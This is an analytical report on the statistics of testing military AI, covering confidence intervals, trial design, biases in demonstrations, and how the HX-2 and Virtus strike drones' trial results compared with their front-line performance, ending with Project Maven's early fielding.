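The three terms are the chances of finding exactly 18, 19 and 20 trucks. Two misses can fall among 20 passes in 190 ways, and one miss in 20 ways, which gives the numbers 190 and 20. The solution is p = 0.683, which makes the terms about 2.0, 0.45 and 0.05 per cent. The upper end of the interval is 98.8 per cent, the rate at which the software would find 18 or fewer trucks only 2.5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 68 to 99 per cent.

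The "95 per cent" means that if testers repeated the 20 passes many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. In such a small test, one more miss makes a considerable difference. For 17 successes in 20, Lu's interval is 62 to 97 per cent. For 90 successes in 100, it narrows to between 82 and 95 per cent.

A common textbook shortcut assumes that scores scatter symmetrically around the true rate. For 18 trucks found out of 20, it gives a range of 77 to 103 per cent, which is impossible at the upper end. According to *Confidence intervals*, a page of NIST's engineering handbook, symmetrical limits may be inaccurate for small samples. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the exact method guarantees the stated coverage but produces wider intervals than approximate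 methods do. The Wilson interval, a good approximation, still gives 70 to 97 per cent here, so a better formula does little to make up for a small test.

Small tests are even worse at showing which of two systems is better. One company's detector might find 18 of 20 trucks and a rival's 15 of another 20, a gap of 15 percentage points. Two equally good detectors that found 33 of the 40 trucks between them would show a gap at least that large about 41 per cent of the time. In a contest such as Germany's, testers can learn more from the same number of trucks by sending both systems over each one.

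### How many trials a minimum claim needs

A buyer often wants to know only whether a system is good enough. Test statisticians call a system's chance of success in one trial its reliability. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, calculates how many trials it takes to support a claim of 90 per cent reliability. If the reliability were exactly 90 per cent, the probability of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. Since this is below 5 per cent, 29 successes without a failure support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty-eight are not quite enough, because the probability of that run is 5.2 per cent.

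Quality Digest gives the general formula for tests without failures:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here n is the number of trials, rounded up, C is the confidence and R is the reliability. For 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, n is 299. Any failure increases the number:

| Failures in the test | Trials to support 90% reliability | Trials to support 95% | Trials to support 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
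| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

All the figures are for 95 per cent confidence. Confidence is easy to confuse with reliability, and Collins does so in the report's opening summary, which states that 29 trials without failure show 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. Showing that would take 45 failure-free trials.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A detector with a true reliability of 95 per cent exceeds the 90 per cent requirement, but it has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 passes without a miss. In a test of 61 passes with two misses allowed, its chance rises to 41 per cent. A sponsor who wants to accept more good systems while staying strict with bad ones needs a longer test.

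The sponsor could instead accept a system unless the test shows that it falls short, but would then accept many poor ones. In Lu's example, the required detection rate is 95 per cent, and a detector fails a 20-trial test only if it has 16 or fewer successes. A detector that meets the requirement almost always passes, but one with a true rate of 90 per cent also passes 87 per cent of the time, one at 80 per cent passes 41 per cent of the time, and one at 70 per cent passes 11 per cent of the time. The 18 successes at Yuma would be consistent with both a company's claim of 95 per cent and a sceptic's guess of 70 per cent.

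### Ten thousand frames from twenty passes

Collins and Lu both assume independent trials, meaning the result of one does not affect the chance of success in another. Frames from the same video are not independent. If the drone's camera records 500 frames on each of the 20 passes, the test produces 10,000 frames, but those from one pass show the same truck in the same light against the same bushes. If a branch hides the truck in one frame, it probably hides it in the next.

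Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ, between the results for two frames from the same pass. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all the frames in a pass succeed or fail together. Suppose that the detector misses the truck in 10 per cent of all frames and that ρ is 0.3. After a miss in one frame, the chance of a miss in another frame from that pass is then 37 per cent. The number of independent frames that would carry the same information is

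effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of frames and m is the number in each pass. Here it is 10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.3), or about 66. A developer who treats the 10,000 frames as independent would report a success rate of 90 per cent, give or take 0.6 points. The correct margin is about 7 points.

Using a faster camera to double the frames in each pass to 1,000 hardly helps. The effective number stays below 67, because its limit for 20 passes at this correlation is 20 / 0.3. Spreading the original 10,000 frames over 200 passes would raise the effective number to about 637. The passes must also differ from one another. Twenty passes over one truck on one afternoon record the same paint, surroundings and weather, so they count as fewer than 20 independent trials of how well the software finds trucks.

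### Six conditions and 729 combinations

A single success rate also averages over conditions that the brigade may want to know about separately. If the testers chose three levels each of season, time of day, terrain, camouflage, flying height and camera angle, such as open ground, scrub and forest for terrain, there would be 3⁶, or 729, combinations. To support a claim of 90 per cent reliability in every combination, they would need 29 passes without a failure in each, or 21,141 in all.

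The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) calls this kind of problem Dubin's challenge. Henry Dubin, the technical director of the US Army's operational test command, asked how to learn about many scenarios from tests in a few. When there are fewer tests than scenarios, the only way to do this is to assume that the scenarios have something in common and connect them with a statistical model.

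Designed experiments can estimate the effect of each condition without testing every combination, provided the combinations are well chosen. For six conditions at three levels each, one standard plan uses only 27 of the 729 possible combinations. Each level of each condition appears in nine trials, and each pairing of levels from two conditions, such as forest with heavy camouflage, appears in three. To estimate the effect of forest, analysts compare the nine forest trials with the nine on open ground. Both groups contain the same mix of seasons, heights and other conditions, so the effects of those conditions largely cancel out.

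The plan works well only if each condition has roughly the same effect whatever the other conditions are. In that case the analysts have 13 numbers to estimate, an average and two differences for each condition. But a forest might lower the detector's score by 5 points and a camouflage net by another 5, while a net in a forest lowers it by 50. Allowing every pair of conditions to interact adds 60 numbers, and 27 trials are too few to estimate all 73. Nine trials per level are also few when each result is only a hit or a miss. If the detector succeeded in nine of nine trials on open ground and five of nine in forest, the difference could still be luck, so testers would want to repeat the whole plan several times.

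An invented example from the National Research Council shows how assumptions can reduce the number of missiles a test needs. Testers fire one missile at each of four distances, with and without smoke, and measure how far it misses the target. If they treat the eight results separately, each estimate has the full random variation of one shot. If they assume that smoke adds the same error at every distance, the variance, a measure of random variation, falls to 62.5 per cent of the single-shot value. If they also assume that the error grows in a straight line with distance, it falls to 47.5 or 27.5 per cent, depending on the scenario. At 47.5 per cent, they could fire about half as many missiles for the same precision. However, the National Research Council acknowledges that the straight line cannot hold at very short or very long distances, so testers who relied on it there would get precise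 but wrong answers.

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) describe a similar problem in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, drawing on their mission planning work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. Some mathematical models assume that a small change in the inputs leads to a small change in the outcome, but military conditions can change abruptly. A detector's recall might likewise hold steady until leaves cover half of a vehicle, then drop sharply. Testing only at no cover and full cover would not show where the drop occurs. The National Research Council therefore advises testing most where performance changes fastest, which requires some earlier trials to locate that range.

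Testers can also get more from each trial by recording a measurement instead of a hit or a miss. If the drone recognises one truck at 2,000 metres and another at 300, both count as hits, but the second was nearly a miss. By recording the distances, testers could see the effect of a condition in fewer passes.

### Counting laboratory and simulated results

Field trials are expensive, so testers would like to count results from the laboratory and from simulation as well. Bayesian methods can combine this earlier information with new field data, but the answer depends on how much weight the testers give to each. Suppose a detector recognised 950 of 1,000 vehicles in stored images but only 12 of 20, or 60 per cent, in the field. If each image counts as much as a field trial, the combined rate is 962 out of 1,020, or 94 per cent. If each image counts as a hundredth of a field trial, the combined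 rate is 21.5 out of 30, or 72 per cent.

Lu warns against letting earlier information overwhelm the test data, as it does in the first of these calculations. To justify any particular weight, the testers would need to know how well laboratory scores predict field scores for this kind of software, which is what they are trying to measure. Past pairs of laboratory and field scores from similar systems would help, but armed forces have seldom kept them in a usable form. In 1998 the National Academies reported that testers rarely combined operational results with developmental ones, partly because they had no process for archiving test data and no standard way of reporting it.

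*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers should treat everything from a developer's first simulations to results in service as one body of evidence. They would record how closely each source resembles operations and measure how the differences between sources affect performance. The team, which includes a member of DOT&E, illustrates this with drone software that looks for people and vehicles, using original and deliberately blurred video, a basic and a better drone, and video-game scenes alongside combat footage. A map of the errors showed that most missed or wrong detections lay near the edges of the picture, which an overall score would not have revealed.

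Seif and colleagues describe what such a method needs but do not show that it can predict a field score. They also point out that much of the developers' evidence is proprietary, so the Pentagon may see only summaries. For now, simulation is more useful for choosing which conditions to test in the field than for replacing field tests. If a detector does badly on simulated vehicles under nets, the testers can use more of their passes on vehicles under real nets. If the simulation is wrong, they will have used those passes inefficiently, but they will still have measured how the detector performs in the field.

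The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for iterative evaluation as a system's capabilities grow, which is sensible for software that changes every few weeks. But, as with the X-62A's flights, successes with older versions count as trials of the newest one only if the testers have good reason to believe that the changes made no difference.

### How a trial can miss the gap

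More trials reduce random error but not bias, which pushes every result in the same direction. A sponsor can introduce bias without intending to deceive. Lindelauf and Meerveld see a noticeable gap between the abilities defence companies present and what is achievable in complex operations. They complain that companies tend to sell ideas and prototypes instead of validated systems. They name products from Palantir, Avalor and Helsing but report no tests of them, so their article is informed opinion, not measurement. The ways a trial can make a system look better than it is are easier to check.

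Cooperative targets are the most obvious limit on what a demonstration can prove. Examples include the inflatable tank in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise and the F-16 that transmitted its position to the X-62A. A target can also be cooperative simply because people know it is there. An operator who expects a truck on every pass will look harder and accept more of the doubtful alarms than one who has watched an empty road for six hours.

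Company operators can also raise the score because an engineer who built the detector knows which alarms to ignore and how to restart the program when it freezes. A trial with the company's own staff is useful for measuring what the system can do at its best, but an operational test measures something different.

Sponsors also choose the weather, if only to avoid wasting an expensive day on fog. Suppose the drone finds 90 per cent of trucks on the days it flies, but bad weather grounds it on three days in ten. If trucks are equally common on all days, it finds 63 per cent of them overall. Jamming is even harder to include than bad weather, because it can disrupt civilian radio and navigation, and testers may need special permission. A drone that depends on a video link may therefore complete every demonstration without anyone trying to jam it.

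When engineers repeatedly tune software on the same test range, the range becomes a training set. They will correct the errors they see there, and the score will rise even if the corrections work nowhere else. To find out whether the software has improved in general, they need to test it somewhere they have not used before.

Without a pass mark, people can decide what counts as success after they have seen the results. They can also decide afterwards which trials count. Suppose the detector finds 18 of 24 trucks, or 75 per cent. If officials then rule four of the six misses invalid because of dust on the lens, the score becomes 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. The ruling may be reasonable, but people are unlikely to look as hard for reasons to throw out a success. The National Research Council wants testers to agree beforehand on what makes a trial valid and what to do with the data from an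 interrupted one, because the people involved have different interests in the outcome.

Reporting only successes can make a mediocre system look good even if every trial was fair. A detector with a true success rate of 80 per cent has a 21 per cent chance of finding 18 or more trucks out of 20. If its maker enters it in ten such demonstrations, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will find 18 or more in at least one of them. A reader who sees only the best result will overestimate the detector, and no confidence interval calculated from that result alone can correct the mistake.

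### A readiness level applies to one environment

Officials often sum up a successful demonstration as a technology readiness level. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this is misleading for AI. Engineers designed the scale mainly for hardware, which tends to fail in predictable and repeatable ways. An AI system can reach level 7, at which a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail on data unlike its training data. A single field demonstration might not reveal this weakness.

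Browne and Bailey, of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, base their argument on the known brittleness of AI and do not describe a programme that failed after reaching level 7. But Shaya's radar tests support their argument. An assessor who saw a prototype with Shaya's network work, but only in familiar scenes, could have called it ready, although the network was wrong more than three-quarters of the time in new ones. Level 7 also does not measure how well a system works, since a prototype that finds 60 per cent of its targets and one that finds 95 per cent can both reach it.

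The scale is still a reasonable way to record whether the parts of a system work together. Browne and Bailey would add five criteria, which cover test evidence, oversight, data, user preparation and whether the system keeps to its commanders' intent. They set no numerical thresholds, so two assessors could disagree about whether a system meets the criteria. A simpler improvement would be to write the operating envelope next to the level, for instance "level 7 for uncovered trucks in dry desert by day".

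### The case for informal demonstrations

A trial without a pass mark, a large sample or a hidden target can still be useful. The National Research Council recommends small preliminary tests with some operational realism, because they can reveal flaws in the system and difficulties in measuring it before a large test begins. These tests also show how much results vary, which testers need to know to choose the size of the large test. The council wanted operational tests in general to focus more on finding serious faults and less on certifying that a system meets its requirements.

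Finding a fault takes far fewer trials than showing that there is none. A fault that affects one flight in five has an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten flights. In the Squad X story, a day of games was enough to show that Marines could get past the detector. The first Scarlet Dragon exercise had a single target, and that was enough to expose the slow data transfer. If the sponsors had waited until they could afford a formal test, the engineers would have learned of these problems later, when changes cost more.

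The defence is convincing when a demonstration is meant to find faults, but not when officials also use it as evidence that a system is ready to buy. A fault that affects one flight in 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in ten flights, so ten flights without trouble are weak evidence that the fault is absent. Sponsors can avoid most of the confusion by stating before each event whether it is meant to find faults or to support a decision. They can then encourage engineers to experiment freely in fault-finding events without counting the results as evidence for a purchase.

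### Turning a demonstration into a test

If a demonstration is meant to support a decision, the sponsor needs to set the criteria beforehand. For the drone, the sponsor could require recall above 80 per cent, test it on 60 vehicles in different places and on different days, and allow at most six misses. A detector with a true recall of 80 per cent would pass only 3 per cent of the time. One with 90 per cent would pass 61 per cent of the time, and one with 95 per cent would pass 97 per cent of the time. The sponsor would also need to set a limit on false alarms per hour and a rule for invalid trials, and to keep the software unchanged until the test is over.

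A separate team should place the vehicles, leave some areas empty and add a few decoys, without telling the operators or the company where the targets are or how many there are. The test should take place on a range that the developers have not used for tuning. The operators should be soldiers from an ordinary unit, with only the training and technical support that other soldiers would get. If the company's engineers have to step in, the scorers should record it as a failure or at least report it separately.

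An active opponent is harder to fit into a statistical plan because the conditions do not stay fixed. Testers can deal with this by dividing the demonstration into two parts. In one, the vehicles follow the planned mix of terrain, camouflage and times of day, so that analysts can estimate the effect of each. In the other, an opposing unit may use any disguise that would be practical in war, and it gets several days and some knowledge of earlier results so that it can adapt. The score from that part applies only to one opponent with one set of ideas, but it is better evidence of performance in war than a score against vehicles that nobody tried to hide.

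Someone with no stake in the result should score the demonstration, using recorded positions and the software's logs. The scorers should count independent passes or vehicles instead of frames, and give an uncertainty interval with each rate. They also need results for the unit's existing method under the same conditions.

Publishing failures is the feature armed forces are most likely to resist, because a list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help an enemy evade it. They could keep those conditions secret and still publish how many trials they held, how many failed and how many they declared invalid. With those totals, a parliament or an allied buyer could check whether a score of 18 out of 20 was the system's only result or the best of ten results.

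## Did trials of AI strike drones predict their results at the front?

Newspapers have obtained figures on two German strike drones that armed forces usually keep secret. The public can therefore compare trial results with each other and, for one of the drones, with results in combat. Both drones are loitering munitions, which can circle over an area until an operator assigns them a target and which destroy themselves when they strike. Helsing, one of the bidders for Uranos KI, makes the HX-2, which weighs 12 kilograms, takes off from a catapult and can fly up to 100 kilometres. Stark, a Berlin start-up founded in 2024, makes the Virtus, which takes off vertically and has a similar range.

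The HX-2 is meant to use AI to navigate, find targets and track them. According to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, a downward-facing camera compares the terrain with a stored map so the drone can navigate without satellite signals. Another function tracks the chosen target during the final approach. The drone can also pick out possible targets by itself, but in July 2025 Helsing told Janes that Ukraine would not use this feature, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens.

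### Kenya and Germany, late 2025

In October 2025 both drones took part in Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* describes 35-degree heat and torrential rain but mentions no jamming. The Jerusalem Post, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the HX-2 hit 17 times and that the Virtus missed on both of its attempts. Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, counts 15 HX-2 launches, fewer than the reported number of hits. British soldiers carried out all but the first, according to Molinelli, which makes the HX-2 result better evidence than a display by the company's own crew. Stark brought four drones and launched two, and two people told the Financial Times that the company would not let soldiers fly them.

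A few days earlier, at a German trial near Munster, the HX-2 had scored five hits and the Virtus had missed twice. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) reports that one Virtus missed by more than 150 metres and crashed into woodland. Pflueger (2026), who opposes buying such weapons, quotes a newspaper report that the drones in the German trial carried no live warheads.

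The German armed forces tested both drones again on the Altmark training range in early December. Their inspector general, Carsten Breuer, then put each drone's probability of destroying a target above 90 per cent. Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, mention a video of an attack on a truck-sized target and place the HX-2's 17 hits at Munster rather than in Kenya. The Altmark drones also flew without live warheads, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Németország sikeresen tesztelte új kamikazedrónját* (2025).

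Breuer did not say how many attempts or hits there were. Ten hits in 11 attempts would be "above 90 per cent", but would also be compatible with a true rate of 60 per cent. The Virtus's change since October is remarkable, because a drone with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would have only a one in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. Either Stark had corrected a serious fault within weeks, or the December test was much easier, or both.

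### The front line and a second exercise

Ukrainian soldiers were testing the HX-2 at the front during the same months. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a leaked presentation, dated 20 November 2025, from a unit in the German defence ministry. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) relays the presentation's main finding, that only 25 per cent of the HX-2s launched successfully in tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a specialist drone unit. The reports do not give the number of attempts. One success in four attempts would be compatible with a true rate of 1 to 81 per cent, and 25 in 100 with a rate of 17 to 35 per cent.

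A second leak did include counts. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of a Politico article, reports that the HX-2 reached its target in five of 14 deployments (35.7 per cent). Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays a report in the German newspaper Welt, traces the figure to a Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry.

The 25 per cent launch rate and the 35.7 per cent hit rate cannot both be shares of the same attempts, since a drone that never takes off cannot hit anything. The 14 deployments may include only drones that took off, or they may come from a different set of tests. Multiplying the two rates gives about nine hits per 100 attempted launches, but this is valid only if both figures describe the same tests, which no report establishes.

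Later accounts from the front are mixed. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a mission its reporter watched near Pokrovsk in March. The motor failed to start at first, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It eventually took off, but the sky clouded over, the pilot had difficulty navigating and the crew aborted the mission. The crew hit a truck on its next mission, when the reporter was not present. In August, soldiers of another brigade put the hit rate at about 80 per cent in a Ukrainian state media video, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, but they gave no counts either.

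Between those two reports, US soldiers flew the HX-2 in Lithuania during Project Flytrap 5.0, a counter-drone exercise. razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* dates it to between 30 April and 19 May 2026 and mentions active jamming. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*, cites Axios as reporting that 17 drones made 15 successful engagements and had two near-misses. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said the drone could find and track targets and fly "even under jamming". He also said Helsing had come "in force" with its engineers, whose help a unit at the front may not have. Army Recognition's *U.S. soldiers test Helsing HX-2 AI strike drone achieving 15 kills* reports that the organisers collected data in a standard form to compare more than 20 systems. They have not published the data.

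The table gives the exact 95 per cent interval wherever a count exists.

| Date and place | Conditions | Result | 95% interval | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Munster | No live warheads | HX-2: 5 hits, attempts not stated | 48–100% if 5 attempts | The Jerusalem Post; unnamed witnesses |
| October 2025, Munster | No live warheads | Virtus: 0 of 2 | 0–84% | The Jerusalem Post; unnamed witnesses |
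| October 2025, Kenya | Heat, rain, mostly soldiers launching | HX-2: 17 hits, reportedly in 17 flights | 80–100% | The Jerusalem Post, DroneXL; unnamed witnesses |
| October 2025, Kenya | Heat, rain, company crew | Virtus: 0 of 2 | 0–84% | The Jerusalem Post; unnamed witnesses |
| December 2025, Altmark | Truck-sized target, no live warheads | Both: over 90% | No counts | Kohanets and Frolova; official statement |
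| By November 2025, Ukraine | Front line | HX-2: 25% launched | No counts | Espreso; leaked German presentation |
| By January 2026, Ukraine | Front line | HX-2: 5 of 14 | 13–65% | ECCI, Militarnyi; leaked document |
| April–May 2026, Lithuania | Jamming, company engineers present | HX-2: 15 of 17 | 64–99% | Litnarovych; press report, confirmed by Helsing |
| Summer 2026, Ukraine | Front line | HX-2: about 80% | No counts | DraftIDF; soldiers in a state media video |

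The four Virtus misses give an interval of 0 to 60 per cent for the hit rate. This rules out the high rate that the December trial suggested, at least for the drones Stark flew in October.

Luck is also a very poor explanation for the HX-2's fall from 17 hits in 17 flights to five in 14. The two sets contain 31 flights and nine misses. If the drone had been equally good in both places, the chance of all nine misses falling among the 14 front-line flights would have been about one in 10,000 (2,002 of about 20.2 million equally likely combinations). With Molinelli's count of 15 launches in Kenya, the figure is one in 5,000. These calculations treat the flights as independent, but one faulty batch could have spoiled several missions, so the front-line result is weaker evidence about HX-2s in general than the interval suggests.

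### How much of the fall belongs to the algorithm?

Most of the reported causes lie outside the AI. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult. Jamming near the front cut the radio link between drones and their operators. The document on the 14 deployments lists unstable video, limited target acquisition and a rigid touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom. Operators therefore had to fly dangerously close to identify a target, and lost more drones before they could strike.

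Some of the AI was also missing. According to the leaked presentation, the drones for Ukraine should have had mid-flight guidance, final-approach guidance and visual target acquisition. Espreso reports that not all of these features were installed, while Kyiv Post writes that the drones lacked all the AI components needed for them. Missing software cannot misidentify a target, but its absence may have caused the loss of some drones, because map navigation and automatic tracking should keep a drone on course when jamming cuts its link. Those losses would result from a failure to deliver the promised product rather than from the algorithm failing in new conditions.

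The closest thing to a figure for the software's performance comes from a Welt article that Pflueger quotes. In one Ukrainian unit, about 40 per cent of missions ended in a hit or near hit. Almost a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or were lost in flight to jamming or technical defects. Another 15 per cent or so were lost to enemy fire or failed because of faults in target tracking. The passage gives no cause for the remaining quarter, and it does not identify the drone model. If it was the HX-2, tracking faults caused fewer than 15 per cent of missions to fail, unless they also caused some of the unexplained failures.

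The flight near Pokrovsk may have been aborted because the algorithm met conditions it could not handle. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with a map needs to see the ground, and cloud can hide it. DW does not report whether cloud was the cause.

The 64-point difference between Kenya and the front therefore does not measure the gap for one algorithm, because the software was not the same in both places. The published figures are not enough to calculate how much of the difference came from the algorithm. Judging by the reported causes, its effect was probably small compared with those of the catapult, the radio link, the camera and the missing software.

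### What the companies reply

In a statement on the day of the Bloomberg report, Helsing (2026) said that the unit which had tested the HX-2 then asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, and that more than six Ukrainian units wanted to order it. Helsing also said that Ukraine had approved the drone for use at the front after the tests, and cited hit rates at or very close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. It disputed the high rate of launch failures and called the documented hit rate of the first flights encouraging. A German ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation.

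The request for 1,000 more drones is Helsing's best argument. Soldiers who risk their lives to launch a weapon have good reason not to ask for a useless one, and a drone that hits a third of the time can still be worth having if the alternatives are worse. But only the company has reported the request, and Germany pays for the drones, so a Ukrainian unit gives up little by asking for more.

Helsing also told Politico that Ukraine had flown only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s at the front, too few for reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. The small sample leaves the true rate very uncertain, but it is large enough to rule out anything near 100 per cent, because a drone with a true rate of 90 per cent has about a 1 in 800,000 chance of scoring five or fewer hits in 14. Helsing cites 17 flights in Kenya as proof of quality, but that sample is hardly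 larger. According to Defence24, company representatives and defence officials made a stronger argument, that the figures describe an earlier configuration. If so, the figures are weak evidence about the version that Germany will receive, but the successes in Kenya may not apply to it either.

Stark defended its misses by saying that it had crashed "a hundred times" and that this was how it developed the Virtus and delivered it to the front in Ukraine. Several people who spoke to Resilience Media, including competitors, supported the company. A source in the British defence ministry thought that a firm without failures was probably not pushing innovation hard enough, and welcomed real range tests in place of claims that are hard to check. Another source said that an established contractor might have the same problems but could fix them privately at its own test centre. On this view, an army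 that punishes visible failures will slow development and learn less about what it is buying.

Two cases support this argument. The Vector reconnaissance drone made by Quantum Systems, which shares a founder with Stark, had trouble with data links and jamming when it first reached Ukraine. The company fixed these problems after feedback from pilots. Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did badly at first, but a sergeant near Pokrovsk told DW that the company had since improved it and that it now hit more than half of its targets there.

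The argument justifies failing in a trial, but not promising too much before one. While the Virtus was missing its targets, Stark's chief executive told a German broadcaster that feedback put it among the top performers. Nicholas Nelson, an investor, told Resilience Media that "fake it till you make it" can be dangerous in defence. Ukrainian soldiers told the outlet that people can die if a new weapon works less well than the one it replaces. Stark would also have learned more in Kenya if it had launched all four drones and let soldiers fly them.

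### What Germany ordered, and when

In April 2025 Germany announced two contracts for drones to test and, according to Janes, planned to use the results of comprehensive trials to decide on a larger purchase. Days after the October trials, the Financial Times reported that Helsing, Stark and the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall would each receive a contract worth about 300 million euros. Stark's drones had missed every target, and Rheinmetall had reportedly not taken part.

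The front-line figures were public before parliament voted, and two officials had told Politico that the ministry was taking them into account. On 25 February 2026 the budget committee approved 268 million euros each for Helsing and Stark. C4ISRNET's *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026) reports options worth up to a billion euros more for each company if the systems prove mature and parliament agrees. The first contracts were for about 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. Rheinmetall received a 300-million-euro order in April, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *100 Kilometer Reichweite*.

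Germany has so far committed to less than the sums suggest. Parliament allows the armed forces to buy in series only after the drones pass qualification, the official proof that they are safe and effective. In November 2026 the firm orders still covered only the munitions needed for that process, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The contracts also require the makers to keep the drones up to date and include cancellation criteria, so the armed forces can withdraw if later evidence is bad.

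Part of that evidence came from firings with live warheads, mostly at the Meppen test centre. Großwald reports that the Virtus passed this phase at the end of August and the HX-2 in mid-November. The procurement office's text, in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), instead describes live firings of both systems in November. These firings tested whether the warheads worked on impact, which flights without live warheads could not show. The office did not disclose the number of launches or the success rate, as UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* (2026) notes. It describes tests of the approach, the hit and the warhead, but does not mention jamming.

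In late November the army used loitering munitions in a tactical exercise in Lithuania for the first time, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Bundeswehr*. HeadTopics' *Bundeswehr übt Drohnenangriff auf Leopard-2 in Litauen* reports that a Virtus drone without explosives hit a specially prepared Leopard 2 tank in wind and sleet. The exercise gave the army useful experience of bad weather, but a single hit is compatible with almost any success rate. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, expects the first deliveries and troop training by the end of the year. The brigade in Lithuania is to receive the drones from 2027.

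### What the trials could and could not predict

The HX-2's score in Kenya was a good guide to its score in Lithuania. The drone missed twice in 34 flights across the two exercises, both times in Lithuania. If it had been equally likely to miss on any flight, both misses would have fallen in Lithuania 24 per cent of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both scores were much higher than the five hits in 14 at the front. Nobody has published a front-line count for the Virtus, so there is no way to check whether the HX-2's clear lead over it in October carried over to combat.

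A better trial could have caught some of the front-line faults. A launch system that fails three times in four has a 98 per cent chance of failing at least once in three launches. The accounts from Kenya mention no launch failures by the HX-2, so the drones or catapults in Ukraine were probably different or in worse condition. Testing drones picked at random from a delivered batch would reveal bad catapults and missing software. The lack of a zoom matters most when operators must find and identify a target themselves, so a trial with hidden vehicles and decoys would have exposed this weakness.

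A range trial without air defences cannot predict how many drones those defences would stop. In the week to 4 November 2026, Ukraine reported stopping 7,225 of 7,947 Russian drones of the Lancet and Molniya types, or 91 per cent, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). At that rate, drones that hit 95 per cent of the targets they reach would succeed in fewer than nine missions in 100. Russia may stop a smaller share of German drones, and according to the leaked document, technical problems caused most of the early HX-2 losses.

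The German armed forces seem to expect a lower hit rate in war than in trials. hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that they apparently expect at least 25 per cent of drones to hit in combat. At that rate, if attempts are independent, a unit needs about eight drones for a 90 per cent chance of hitting one target, whereas at the rate Breuer announced it would need only one. Fired one at a time, 4,300 HX-2s would score about 1,075 hits at 25 per cent and 3,870 at 90 per cent.

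## Can a force field first and retrain on the spot?

Germany tested its strike drones before ordering them in quantity. The Pentagon took the opposite approach with Project Maven, a programme to recognise objects in drone video. The programme began in April 2017, and its first algorithms were in use in a conflict zone by the end of that year. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, argued that the only way to make such software reliable was to use it on the battlefield before it was ready. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, counts the decision to field it early among Cukor's most controversial.

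Most of the public evidence on how well the approach worked comes from the same reporter, Katrina Manson. She conducted hundreds of interviews for a book on the project, and that article is an excerpt from it. Several reviews and interviews repeat the book's findings but don't independently confirm them.

### From a white dot to Somalia

The project began with a demonstration. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, describes how a colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, who approved the project. The demonstration was good evidence that commercial software could find objects in video taken from above, but it could not show how well the software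 would work in a new landscape, on old military computers or for analysts who had to watch the screen for hours.

Maven's team sent its first algorithms to Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that a team member knew a commander there and that a failure in Somalia would upset few people. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off. At 25 frames a second, a detector that finds a vehicle in 80 per cent of frames would miss it in about five frames every second. It also marked everything it could, whether or not the analysts were interested. The special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. According to another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses.

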